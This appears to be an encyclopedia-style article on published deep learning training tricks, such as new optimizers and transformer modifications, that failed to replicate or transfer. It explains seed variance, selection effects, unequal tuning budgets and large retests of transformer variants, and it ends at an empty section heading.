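# Published deep learning training tricks that failed to replicate or transfer

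## What a training trick is and what it means for one to fail

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training uses data to set those numbers. A training trick is a small change, easy to adopt, that its proposers say reduces the computation needed for training or improves the resulting model. The change may concern the architecture (how the network combines its numbers), the optimizer (the rule that adjusts them), the schedule on which the optimizer's settings vary, or the pruning rule (how to choose which parts of the network to delete). Researchers publish large numbers of these tricks, and many of the reported gains shrink or disappear when other teams retest them.

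Optimizers for language models are a good example. Papers proposing a replacement for AdamW, the standard optimizer, have typically reported training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026, first posted in 2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rivals and found no speedup above 1.4×, and only about 1.1× on their largest models. Much of the difference came from how AdamW had been tuned, since changing one setting in a widely copied recipe made it up to twice as fast. Whether the speedup shrinks with model size is still in dispute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady 1.4× speedup for three of the newer optimizers on models of similar size, if researchers rescale the settings properly as the model grows.

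### A training run and its measurements

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, most of them weights that multiply the network's inputs. A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over the text, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 6 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens.

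At each training step, the computer draws a batch of examples and computes the loss on them, along with the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The optimizer then moves all the parameters slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) trained their smaller translation model for 100,000 steps of about 0.4 seconds each, which took 12 hours on eight graphics processors. Each batch contained about 25,000 tokens of source text and about 25,000 tokens of translation. They estimated that the run took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications. FLOPs measure the amount of computation, while training time also depends on the hardware and how well the code uses it.

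A model can fit its training data closely and still predict new text badly, so researchers hold back some validation data and compare methods by their loss on it. Because researchers also use this loss to choose settings, careful studies keep separate test data and use it only once, at the end.

Those settings are called hyperparameters, and someone must choose them before training because the run does not learn them from data. The most important is the learning rate, which scales each step. For AdamW alone, Wen and colleagues searched over eight hyperparameters, including batch size and the number of warmup steps during which the learning rate climbs from zero. People mostly find good values by trial, and a method's tuning budget is the number of trial runs they allow it. The baseline is the standard method they compare a new one against.

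The result of a training run depends partly on the random seed, the number that initializes the random number generator and so determines the initial weights and usually the order of the data. Repeating a run with another seed gives a slightly different loss, and the spread across such repeats is called the seed variance. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) reports a mean loss of 2.182 with a standard deviation of 0.005 across five baseline runs of 65,536 steps. One modification lowered the mean to 2.179, a difference that seed variance could easily produce. Another lowered it to 2.127, which is 11 standard deviations below the baseline.

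Wen and colleagues define speedup as the amount of training data AdamW would need to match a rival optimizer's final loss, divided by the amount the rival used. They estimate the amount AdamW would need from a curve fitted to its final loss as a function of training data. If AdamW would need 14 billion tokens to match a rival trained on 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4×.

### From gradient descent to AdamW

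Let $\theta_t$ be the list of all parameters after step $t$, $g_t$ the gradient at that step, and $\alpha_t$ the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) simply subtracts $\alpha_t g_t$ from the parameters; "stochastic" refers to the random choice of each batch. SGD with momentum also remembers earlier gradients:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + \alpha_t\, g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - m_t$$

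Here $m_t$ is the momentum, a running sum of gradients in which the older ones are multiplied by a factor $\beta$ (between 0 and 1) at each step. Movement in a consistent direction builds up, and noise that differs from batch to batch partly cancels.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, gives each parameter its own effective step size. It keeps one moving average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, with every operation applied entry by entry:

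$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha_t \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

$\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly old gradients fade from the two averages. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the first steps. Dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ (where $t$ is an exponent) corrects for this. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.001$, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Multiplying every gradient by 100 leaves the step almost unchanged, because the factor cancels in the fraction. A parameter seldom moves by more than about $\alpha$ in one step.

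AdamW changes one thing: the treatment of weight decay, the practice of shrinking all weights slightly at every step so that they do not grow too large. Software libraries used to do this by adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. With plain SGD, the penalty and direct shrinking come to the same thing once $\lambda$ is rescaled by the learning rate. With Adam they do not, since the penalty's gradient also goes through the division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, and weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took the decay out of the gradient and applied it separately. In the form that *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives for current practice, the update is:

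$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha_t \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \alpha_t \lambda\, \theta_{t-1}$$

AdamW is a training trick that lasted. Loshchilov and Hutter reported a 15% relative improvement in test error on image recognition, and other teams widely adopted the change. However, codebases that offer "AdamW" can need quite different settings because they implement weight decay differently. In the original version, the schedule scales the decay but the base learning rate $\alpha$ does not. In the other version, $\alpha$ scales it too, so copying a value of $\lambda$ from one to the other changes the decay by a factor of $\alpha$, or 1,000-fold at Adam's default learning rate.

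AdamW treats each entry of a weight matrix separately, while matrix-based optimizers transform the gradient of the whole matrix together. Muon, for example, makes the update roughly equally strong across the matrix's different directions. This takes more arithmetic per step.

### The transformer block

Many architectural tricks replace just one part of the transformer, the usual architecture for language models, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, and each block updates one vector per token. The attention layer lets tokens exchange information. It computes a query, a key and a value from every vector, compares each query with all the keys, and returns a weighted average of the values, $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns scores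 into weights that add up to 1. The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately as $\max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$, where the matrices $W_1, W_2$ and offsets $b_1, b_2$ are learned and $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the activation function. A residual connection adds each layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to compute a correction. Normalization rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. The original design normalized after each layer, but according to Fedus and colleagues, later implementations all normalize before it because models then train more effectively.

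### How a trick can fail

*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch et al., 2024) reviewed 101 papers and found that researchers use "repeatability", "reproducibility" and "replicability" interchangeably. For training tricks, two terms are enough. A trick replicates if another team gets the reported gain again in the original setting. It transfers if the gain persists when the codebase, task, model family, scale or tuning budget changes. Only 4% of the reviewed papers focused on something like transfer, namely whether the original code gives similar results on new data.

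How much a failure proves depends on what the original claim predicted. *What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) defines a replication as a study in which any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim. It adds that a negative outcome may mean the finding holds under narrower conditions than people had recognized. It helps to distinguish the claim ("this optimizer halves the compute needed to train language models") from the idea behind it ("using the curvature of the loss helps").

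Sometimes the gain disappears even in the original setting. Another team runs the same code with new seeds, and the new method and the baseline perform equally well. The reported gain was then probably luck or an error. This removes the evidence for the claim, but it is weaker evidence against the idea, which may never have been properly tested.

In other cases the gain replicates but vanishes once someone tunes the baseline. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes an example from language modeling. A series of improvements credited to new architectures turned out to come from better hyperparameters, and with equal tuning a nearly unmodified design from 1997, the LSTM, performed best. This kind of failure is the most direct evidence against an idea because it identifies a different cause for the gain, but only if the new method received the same tuning budget as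 the baseline. A trick that loses its advantage may still be useful if it makes good settings easier to find, but that is a different claim and needs its own test.

A gain can also hold in one training setup or task but not in another. Sophia, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss, had a reported speedup of 2× over AdamW, whose learning rate Sophia's developers had tuned. Wen and colleagues noticed that the codebase did not fully shuffle the training data, and that AdamW's best learning rate was much lower there than with proper shuffling. In their own setup, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models below 0.5 billion parameters. Fedus and colleagues tested transparent attention, which adds weighted connections between distant layers. It did slightly better than the baseline on translation (26.8 against 26.6 on the standard score), but on a set of language understanding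 tasks it scored 54, while the baseline scored about 71.

Changing another component of the model can also reverse a trick's effect. In the same experiments, using one matrix for both the decoder's input and its output lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.827 under one way of encoding token positions, but raised it from 1.865 to 1.871 under another. These differences are close to the variation between random seeds, so the reversal is weak evidence by itself.

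Failure to transfer refutes the claim that a trick works generally, but the trick may still work in its original setting. A single failure may also have a more ordinary explanation. Fedus and colleagues considered an unusual codebase, unusual tasks, untuned hyperparameters, and mistakes in their own implementations before concluding that the modifications they tested often do not transfer. Poor tuning may also explain why a gain fades as models grow. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains*, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters drops below 1.1× under a scaling rule that works well for AdamW.

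Lastly, a trick may save steps but not time. If it cuts the number of steps by a factor $s$ and makes each step $c$ times as slow, it saves time only when $s$ is larger than $c$. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two small image models, with five seeds each. At equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. At equal training time, Muon still did better on the image models, but AdamW had the lower average validation loss on the language models, by 3.4% and 7.0%. Muon's optimizer steps took up more than half of the training time, and AdamW's took up less than a tenth. On the larger language model, Muon processed data at 47% of AdamW's rate, so it would have had to cut the data needed by a factor of more than 2.1 to save time.

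This kind of failure is no evidence against the idea. Models trained with Muon did learn more from each token, but the overhead of one implementation offset that gain in tests on models of at most 34 million parameters. Wen and colleagues cite work that reduces the extra time matrix-based optimizers need to below 10% per step. But wall-clock time is what matters to someone deciding what to run today.

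### The question

Some simple training tricks were discovered late and helped a great deal. *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls that in the twentieth century nobody knew how to train networks of several layers, and that part of the remedy was to choose the initial weights a little more cleverly. Whether many such easy improvements remain to be found matters because, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a rapid run of software-only progress in AI is more plausible if improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. Answering that question requires counting both the tricks that lasted and those that looked just as good when they were published but did not last.

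## How chance, selection and uneven tuning create gains that vanish

Even if no published training trick worked, many would have looked good when they came out, because results vary by chance, researchers report the best ones, and they often tune a new method more carefully than its baseline. Elementary probability gives a rough estimate of each effect's size.

### The best of many noisy results

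Suppose a team tries 20 tricks, none of which has any effect, and trains one model with each. The 20 losses differ only by chance. If they follow a normal distribution around the baseline's average loss, the best trick will on average beat the baseline by 1.87 standard deviations, but its expected gain on a rerun with new seeds is zero. The average lead is 1.16 standard deviations with 5 tricks and 2.51 with 100. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.005 at a loss of 2.182, so the best of 20 useless tricks would average about 0.009 below the baseline.

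Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Anyone who picks the highest of several noisy measurements also picks for luck, so the winner's measurement tends to overstate its quality. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) traces how the bias builds up when $K$ equally good models collect scores on one test example after another:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k S_{n,k}\Big] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi_K(S_{i-1})\big], \qquad \varphi_K(u) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k (u_k + Y_k)\Big] - \max_k u_k$$

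Here $S_{n,k}$ is model $k$'s total after $n$ examples, measured from the average that all the models share, and $Y_k$ is its score on the next example. The term $\varphi_K$ is largest when the models are tied, because any of them may then move into first place, and close to zero when one model's total is far above the rest. With a single model there is no bias, because there is nothing to select.

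If some tricks do work, selection shrinks gains without erasing them. If true effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and measurement noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected true effect is the measured effect times $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. When $\tau = \sigma$, the gain on retest should be half the original on average, so a trick whose gain shrinks may still be useful.

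A significance test is the usual protection against luck. At the 5% threshold, a useless trick passes one time in 20, so a team that runs 19 independent tests of useless tricks has a $1 - 0.95^{19} = 62\%$ chance of at least one false win. This is the multiple comparisons problem. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.26%, which also makes small real gains harder to detect. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) note in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the correction becomes very strict in competitions with hundreds of entrants, where the choice of a winner is always somewhat arbitrary.

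*Winner's Curse?*, a 2018 position paper by Sculley, Snoek and colleagues, argued that empirical results in machine learning were multiplying faster than experiments were becoming more rigorous.

### How large the noise is

Bouthillier and colleagues measured the noise in results on five tasks in image recognition, text classification and protein binding. They varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 200 models for each. The choice of which examples to train and test on caused the most variance. The random initial weights, which most evaluations focus on, generally caused less than half as much. Repeating the hyperparameter search, with 200 trials each time, caused about as much variance as the initial weights did.

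Averaging over seeds therefore removes less noise than it seems to. If a team tunes once and then trains $k$ models with the settings it found, all $k$ results share whatever was lucky or unlucky about that search. With a correlation $\rho$ between results that each have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as $k$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, 100 runs were at best about as informative as two runs that each had their own hyperparameter search.

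They also compared this noise with improvements listed on the website Papers with Code. The average improvement was about 2.0 standard deviations of the benchmark noise, close to the gain expected from the best of 20 useless tricks. The improvements may still be real, because methods tested on the same examples share part of the noise, but one run of each method is weak evidence that one is better. These tasks were also fairly small. Noise is proportionally much smaller in language model training, where the standard deviation of 0.005 above is only 0.2% of the loss.

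The choice of benchmark is another source of luck. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase for the many factors other than a method's quality that can make it appear superior. They used the scores of some 55 models on SuperGLUE, a language understanding benchmark with eight tasks, to re-rank the models on every subset of the tasks. Six different models came first in at least one of the 70 possible four-task subsets, and almost 60 of those subsets gave a different top three.

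In fields without an agreed benchmark, such as recommender systems, researchers can choose tasks that suit their method. If a useless trick has independent, normally distributed results on eight tasks, and its inventors report only the best four, the average reported gain is 0.73 standard deviations. A fixed set of tasks prevents this selection, though it still favors methods that happen to suit those tasks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends ranking models on a shared test set as a practice that has worked.

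### What share of published wins is real

How many wins are false depends on how many tricks work in the first place. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the share of statistically significant findings that are true. Let $\pi$ be the prior rate, meaning the share of tested tricks that work. Let the power $1-\beta$ be the probability that a working trick passes the test, and the threshold $\alpha$ the probability that a useless one passes. Then

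$$\text{share real} = \frac{(1-\beta)\,\pi}{(1-\beta)\,\pi + \alpha\,(1-\pi)}$$

If researchers test 1,000 tricks and 100 of them work, tests with 80% power would detect 80 of those. At a 5% significance threshold, 45 of the 900 useless tricks would pass too. Only 80 of the 125 apparent gains, or 64%, would be real, even if every test were run correctly.

Publication bias hides how many attempts a win took. It does not directly lower that 64%, which is a share of the wins. Suppose five teams test each trick and publish only if it wins. Nearly all of the 100 working tricks get into print, but so do 204 of the useless ones, because each has a $1-0.95^5 = 23\%$ chance of passing at least once. The share of published tricks that work falls to 33%. If all five teams published every result, readers could correct for this, because they would see when a trick had won exactly one of its five tests.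 Such a trick would have about a 1 in 290 chance of being real.

Ioannidis also models bias, defining $u$ as the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive, for instance by selecting which results to report. With $u = 20\%$, another 4 working tricks and 171 useless ones count as wins, and the share of wins that are real drops to 28%.

The table applies these formulas to three prior rates. Its last column uses a false positive rate of about 10% and a false negative rate of about 75%, which Bouthillier and colleagues found in simulations that compared one run of each method.

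| Tricks that work | One test, 80% power, 5% threshold | Same test with 20% bias | At least one win among five teams | One run of each method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| 10% | 64% | 28% | 33% | 22% |
| 50% | 94% | 78% | 82% | 71% |

The prior rate matters more than anything else here, but it is unknown for training tricks, so the table cannot show that most published tricks are false. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that Ioannidis's argument is partly circular because the model assumes that studies provide little evidence. For example, under the formula for bias, if 20% of negative results become positive regardless of whether the claim is true, no study, however large, can raise the odds in favor of the claim more than fivefold.

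Another objection is that tricks have effects of varying size rather than simply working or failing. Neves, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, repeated the analysis with effects drawn from continuous distributions, counting an effect as true if it exceeded a minimum size, and the results changed little. For well-powered exploratory studies with a prior rate of 9% and 30% bias, the share of findings that were true fell from 20% to 17% when the effects followed a single normal distribution. Published estimates also exaggerated the real effects, most of all when power was low.

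Replication helps a great deal, according to *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007). If an independent team retests the 125 wins in the first example with the same power and threshold, about 64 working tricks and 2 useless ones win again, so 97% of the repeated wins are real. Machine learning makes poor use of replication. Its conferences have no official way to criticize flawed papers and correct the record, according to *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025).

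### More trials, better results

Unequal tuning produces gains that do survive a rerun. In random search, a team trains a method with $k$ randomly chosen settings and keeps the best. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derive the expected result. If $F(v)$ is the probability that one trial scores at most $v$, then all $k$ trials score at most $v$ with probability $F(v)^k$. The probability that the best score is exactly $v$ is the difference between two such terms, so

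$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } k] = \sum_v v\,\big(F(v)^k - F(v^-)^k\big)$$

where $F(v^-)$ is the probability of a score below $v$. Unless every setting scores the same, this rises with $k$. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 5 trials is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 50 is 2.25 above it. A method with 50 trials thus beats an identical method with 5 trials by about 1.1 standard deviations. These are standard deviations across settings, which can be far larger than those across seeds, since a bad learning rate can ruin a run.

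A gain from a better learning rate, unlike one from a lucky seed, will persist when someone repeats the original comparison. It disappears only when someone gives the baseline the same tuning budget as the new method. That budget should include the informal trials the method's inventors ran while developing it. A baseline with settings copied from an earlier paper may have had no trials on the task being tested.

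Which method wins can also depend on the budget, even when both methods get the same budget. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple linear method, with a convolutional neural network at classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and the network did with more. On a similar task, they compared three ways of representing words. Fixed word vectors were best with under two hours of computation, and adding a frozen pretrained model was best between about six hours and a day. With ten days, continuing to train the pretrained model as well was better. A claim that one method beats another is therefore incomplete without the budget. None of the 50 language-processing papers from 2018 that they checked reported everything they recommend reporting.

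Their estimate is biased and tends to be too low, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, which also derives an unbiased alternative. The bias changes the exact height of the curve, but more trials still help.

### Why a general optimizer should never lose, and why it does

Some comparisons between optimizers can be settled by mathematics alone if tuning is unlimited. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) says that one optimizer includes another if it can match the other's updates as closely as desired, whatever the other's settings. SGD with momentum includes plain SGD, since setting the momentum to zero gives plain SGD. Less obviously, Adam includes SGD with momentum.

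Adam divides the averaged gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, the denominator is nearly $\epsilon$ for every parameter, and Adam no longer gives each parameter its own step size:

$$\theta_t \approx \theta_{t-1} - \frac{\alpha_t}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}$$

Now choose Adam's learning rate as $\alpha_t = \epsilon\,\eta_t\,(1-\beta_1^t)/(1-\beta_1)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate wanted for SGD with momentum, and write $u_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1)$. Since $m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t$, this gives

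$$u_t = \beta_1 u_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t \approx \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\, u_t$$

This is SGD with momentum $\beta_1$. It applies the learning rate after summing the gradients rather than before, which makes no difference when the learning rate is constant. The approximation becomes exact as $\epsilon$ grows. If $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ is 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 1, each step is about 1% too small.

Adam's best achievable result is therefore at least as good as that of SGD with momentum. If Adam does worse, the search has missed the right settings, which can be far from the usual ones. For example, with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, imitating momentum with a learning rate of 0.1 requires $\alpha = 1$ after the first steps. This learning rate is 1,000 times Adam's default, and $\epsilon$ is 100 million times its default. Papers on optimizers usually leave $\epsilon$ at the default, but in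 experiments by Choi and colleagues on four tasks, its best values spanned ten orders of magnitude. With tens to hundreds of trials per task, the more general optimizer never did worse than its special case by more than the margin of error.

At small budgets the guarantee helps little, because each extra hyperparameter makes good settings harder to find. Suppose a third of each hyperparameter's range is good, independently of the others. Random search over one hyperparameter has a 96% chance of finding a good value within 8 trials. With four, only 1 in 81 settings is good, so 16 trials succeed with probability $1-(80/81)^{16} = 18\%$, and reaching 95% takes about 240 trials. If the defaults for the other three are decent, it is better to tune only the learning rate. Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, found this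 pattern for Adam on classification tasks at budgets of up to 16 trials.

They also criticized Choi and colleagues for choosing the search ranges separately for each task, which takes knowledge that an ordinary user may not have. Choi and colleagues chose the ranges after preliminary runs and acknowledged that this effort is hard to quantify. The two results are compatible, because Choi and colleagues' result describes what an optimizer can do, while the other describes what a user with few trials is likely to get.

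Some published wins are also less impressive because the modified method includes the baseline as a special case. Many tricks have a strength setting, and setting it to zero turns the trick off. With enough tuning, such a method will match or beat the baseline on validation data even if the trick is useless, because the search can always choose zero and any lucky run at another strength counts as a gain.

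### From a small loss difference to a large speedup

Small errors in loss become large errors when researchers convert them into compute. Suppose loss falls with compute $C$ as $L = kC^{-\gamma}$. To lower its loss from $L_1$ to $L_2$, the baseline must multiply its compute by

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1}{L_2}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* cites estimates of $\gamma$ as low as 0.05 for language models and calculates that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. The 40% comes from dividing 2% by 0.05, using the approximation $dC/C = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\,dL/L$. The exact factor is $0.98^{-20} = 1.50$, so the baseline needs 50% more compute to reach a 2% lower loss. Equivalently, a method with a 2% lower loss could match the baseline with 33% less compute.

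By the same formula, a 1.1× speedup corresponds to a loss only 0.5% lower, a 1.4× speedup to 1.7% and a 2× speedup to 3.4%. The best of the 20 useless tricks above had a loss 0.4% lower by luck, which would look like a speedup of 1.09×. Seed variance of that size can explain a small claimed speedup but not a doubling, for which a badly tuned baseline is a much better explanation.

A pure power law implies that loss would approach zero with enough compute, but text is never fully predictable. A more realistic formula is $L = E + kC^{-\gamma}$, where $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The change in loss should then be measured relative to the reducible part, $L - E$. If $L = 3$ and $E = 1.5$, a 2% change in the loss is 4% of the reducible part, and with $\gamma = 0.05$ the compute factor would rise from 1.50 to $0.96^{-20} = 2.26$. But the exponent has to change when $E$ is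 subtracted. To have the same slope at that point, the new curve needs $\gamma = 0.1$, and the factor is again $0.96^{-10} = 1.50$.

The two formulas give more different results at larger scales. Once the loss has fallen to 2, a 2% change is 8% of the reducible part, and the factor is $0.92^{-10} = 2.30$, while the pure power law still gives 1.50. Subtracting irreducible loss therefore changes the estimated speedup little near the measured data but a lot in extrapolation, where a small error in loss also distorts the estimate more.

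### Do significance tests suit deep learning?

There are good reasons to doubt that significance tests across seeds show which gains will last. Two different optimizers hardly ever perform exactly alike, so with enough runs even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. For the largest models, few teams can afford to repeat a run at all. A test across seeds also holds the codebase, task and tuning budget fixed, although these are the things that change when a trick fails to transfer. *Worst of Both Worlds*, which compares errors in machine learning with psychology's replication crisis, discusses the risks of misdiagnosing where errors come from.

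To address the first problem, Bouthillier and colleagues propose estimating how often method A beats method B in paired runs, and accepting A only if this probability is reliably above 50% and could plausibly be 75% or more. For normally distributed results with equal spread, 75% corresponds to a difference of about one standard deviation. In their simulations, this rule gave about 5% false positives and 30% false negatives. The common practice of comparing averages against a fixed margin missed about 90% of real improvements, even with 50 runs, because the researchers set the margin at the size of a typical published gain.

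Computing time is a smaller obstacle for small models. Repeating the hyperparameter search for each of 100 runs took 1,070 hours, while tuning once and varying everything else took 21 hours and was good enough for most comparisons.

The third objection is valid, because no number of seeds can show that a gain will transfer. But it does not weaken the case for expecting gains to vanish. The winner's curse and the advantage of extra trials arise whenever someone picks the best of several results, with or without a significance test. In language model training, seed variance is small compared with the effect of a badly chosen hyperparameter, so a retest with equal tuning budgets is more informative than ten more seeds of the original comparison.

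## Transformer modifications retested in one codebase

Two teams, each working in a single codebase, rebuilt dozens of published transformer changes and trained each one with the baseline's settings. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., Google, 2021) used a model of 223 million parameters, and *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu et al., Tencent, 2026) used models of 1.2 and 3 billion. Both teams concluded that most changes do not transfer. The 2021 result holds up well for the setting it covers. The 2026 result is weaker than its title implies, partly because several of the methods differed from their published versions. In addition, all seven of the small gains that could be remeasured at 3 billion parameters persisted, though an eighth change that had helped at 1.2 billion failed to train at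 the larger size.

### The 2021 retest

The baseline was an encoder-decoder transformer, with 12 layers to process the input text and 12 to generate the output. Narang and colleagues pretrained each variant to fill in missing stretches of web text, for 524,288 steps or about 34 billion tokens. They ran the first eighth of pretraining with five seeds and the full length once. They then trained each model further on language understanding (SuperGLUE), summarization and question answering, and separately trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German. They kept hyperparameters fixed throughout and, where possible, roughly matched each variant to the baseline in number of parameters or operations.

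Of the 51 variants in the main comparison, 15 ended with a lower loss than the baseline. Only 10 of those were lower by more than 0.015, three times the baseline's seed variance early in training.

| Variant | Final loss | SuperGLUE | Translation score | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | 71.7 | 26.6 | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.0 | 27.0 | 3.53 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 75.5 | 27.1 | 3.68 |
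| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 75.4 | 26.8 | 3.18 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.821 | 76.8 | 26.8 | 2.24 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.863 | 73.7 | 26.6 | 3.09 |
| Dynamic convolution | 2.047 | 58.3 | 17.0 | 2.65 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 70.1 | 23.9 | 0.88 |

The changes that helped fell into three overlapping groups. Some were minor, such as a new activation function, a simpler normalization, or separate matrices for input and output tokens. Others used more parameters or took longer to run. The Switch Transformer, which chooses a feed-forward layer for each token from a large set, had 1.1 billion parameters, and the mixture of softmaxes, which blends several output distributions, ran 36% slower than the baseline. Researchers had developed several of the successful changes, including the Switch Transformer, in the same codebase.

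More ambitious redesigns mostly did worse. The Evolved Transformer, designed by automated search, performed slightly worse than the baseline. Dynamic convolution, which replaces attention with a weighted average over nearby tokens, performed much worse.

SwiGLU was the best change that added neither parameters nor time. It replaces the feed-forward layer $\max(0,\,xW_1)\,W_2$ (leaving out the offsets) with

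$$\big(\mathrm{swish}(xW)\odot xV\big)\,W_2, \qquad \mathrm{swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. One projection of the token's vector thus controls how much of another gets through. SwiGLU has three matrices and the original layer has two, so the hidden vector must be a third shorter to keep the parameter count equal. GeGLU, a close relative that uses a slightly different curve in place of swish, reached a loss of 1.792.

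RMSNorm simplifies layer normalization, the standard method. For a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the two are

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma\odot\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma\odot\frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

with learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$. RMSNorm skips subtracting the mean and adding an offset, and it made training about 5% faster.

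Narang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different way of encoding token positions. SwiGLU's lead in loss grew from 0.049 to 0.059. RMSNorm's lead fell from 0.017 to 0.009, and its SuperGLUE score dropped just below the baseline's, though it kept its speed advantage. The evidence that SwiGLU improves the model is therefore stronger than the evidence that RMSNorm does.

### Why the other changes failed

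Fixed hyperparameters may have put some methods at a disadvantage, so Narang and colleagues tuned one of them, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly instead of stacking different blocks. Its inventors had reported better results than the standard transformer. Before tuning, its loss after 65,536 steps was 2.40, against 2.182 for the baseline. The team tried 25 configurations, varying the number of repetitions, the learning rate schedule and other settings. Only two improved on the original configuration, and the best reached 2.265, closing about 60% of the gap. But the successful settings cut the repetitions from 16 to 2 and made the model slightly larger, which removed much of what made the method distinctive.

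Errors in the reimplementations were another possible cause. The team asked the researchers who proposed 12 techniques to check its code. Six replied and all confirmed that it was correct, which is reassuring but leaves half of those techniques unchecked.

They also doubted that their codebase was to blame, since a co-author of the original transformer had written it and researchers had used it to get leading results. They did not blame the choice of tasks either, since these covered most common uses of transformers in language processing. That left their fifth explanation, that such changes often do not transfer. This fits the evidence but does little to explain why they fail to transfer. The success of changes developed in the same codebase suggests that implementation details matter a great deal, as Narang and colleagues conjectured. A codebase's default settings may also suit the methods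 developed in it.

### Rankings that change with scale

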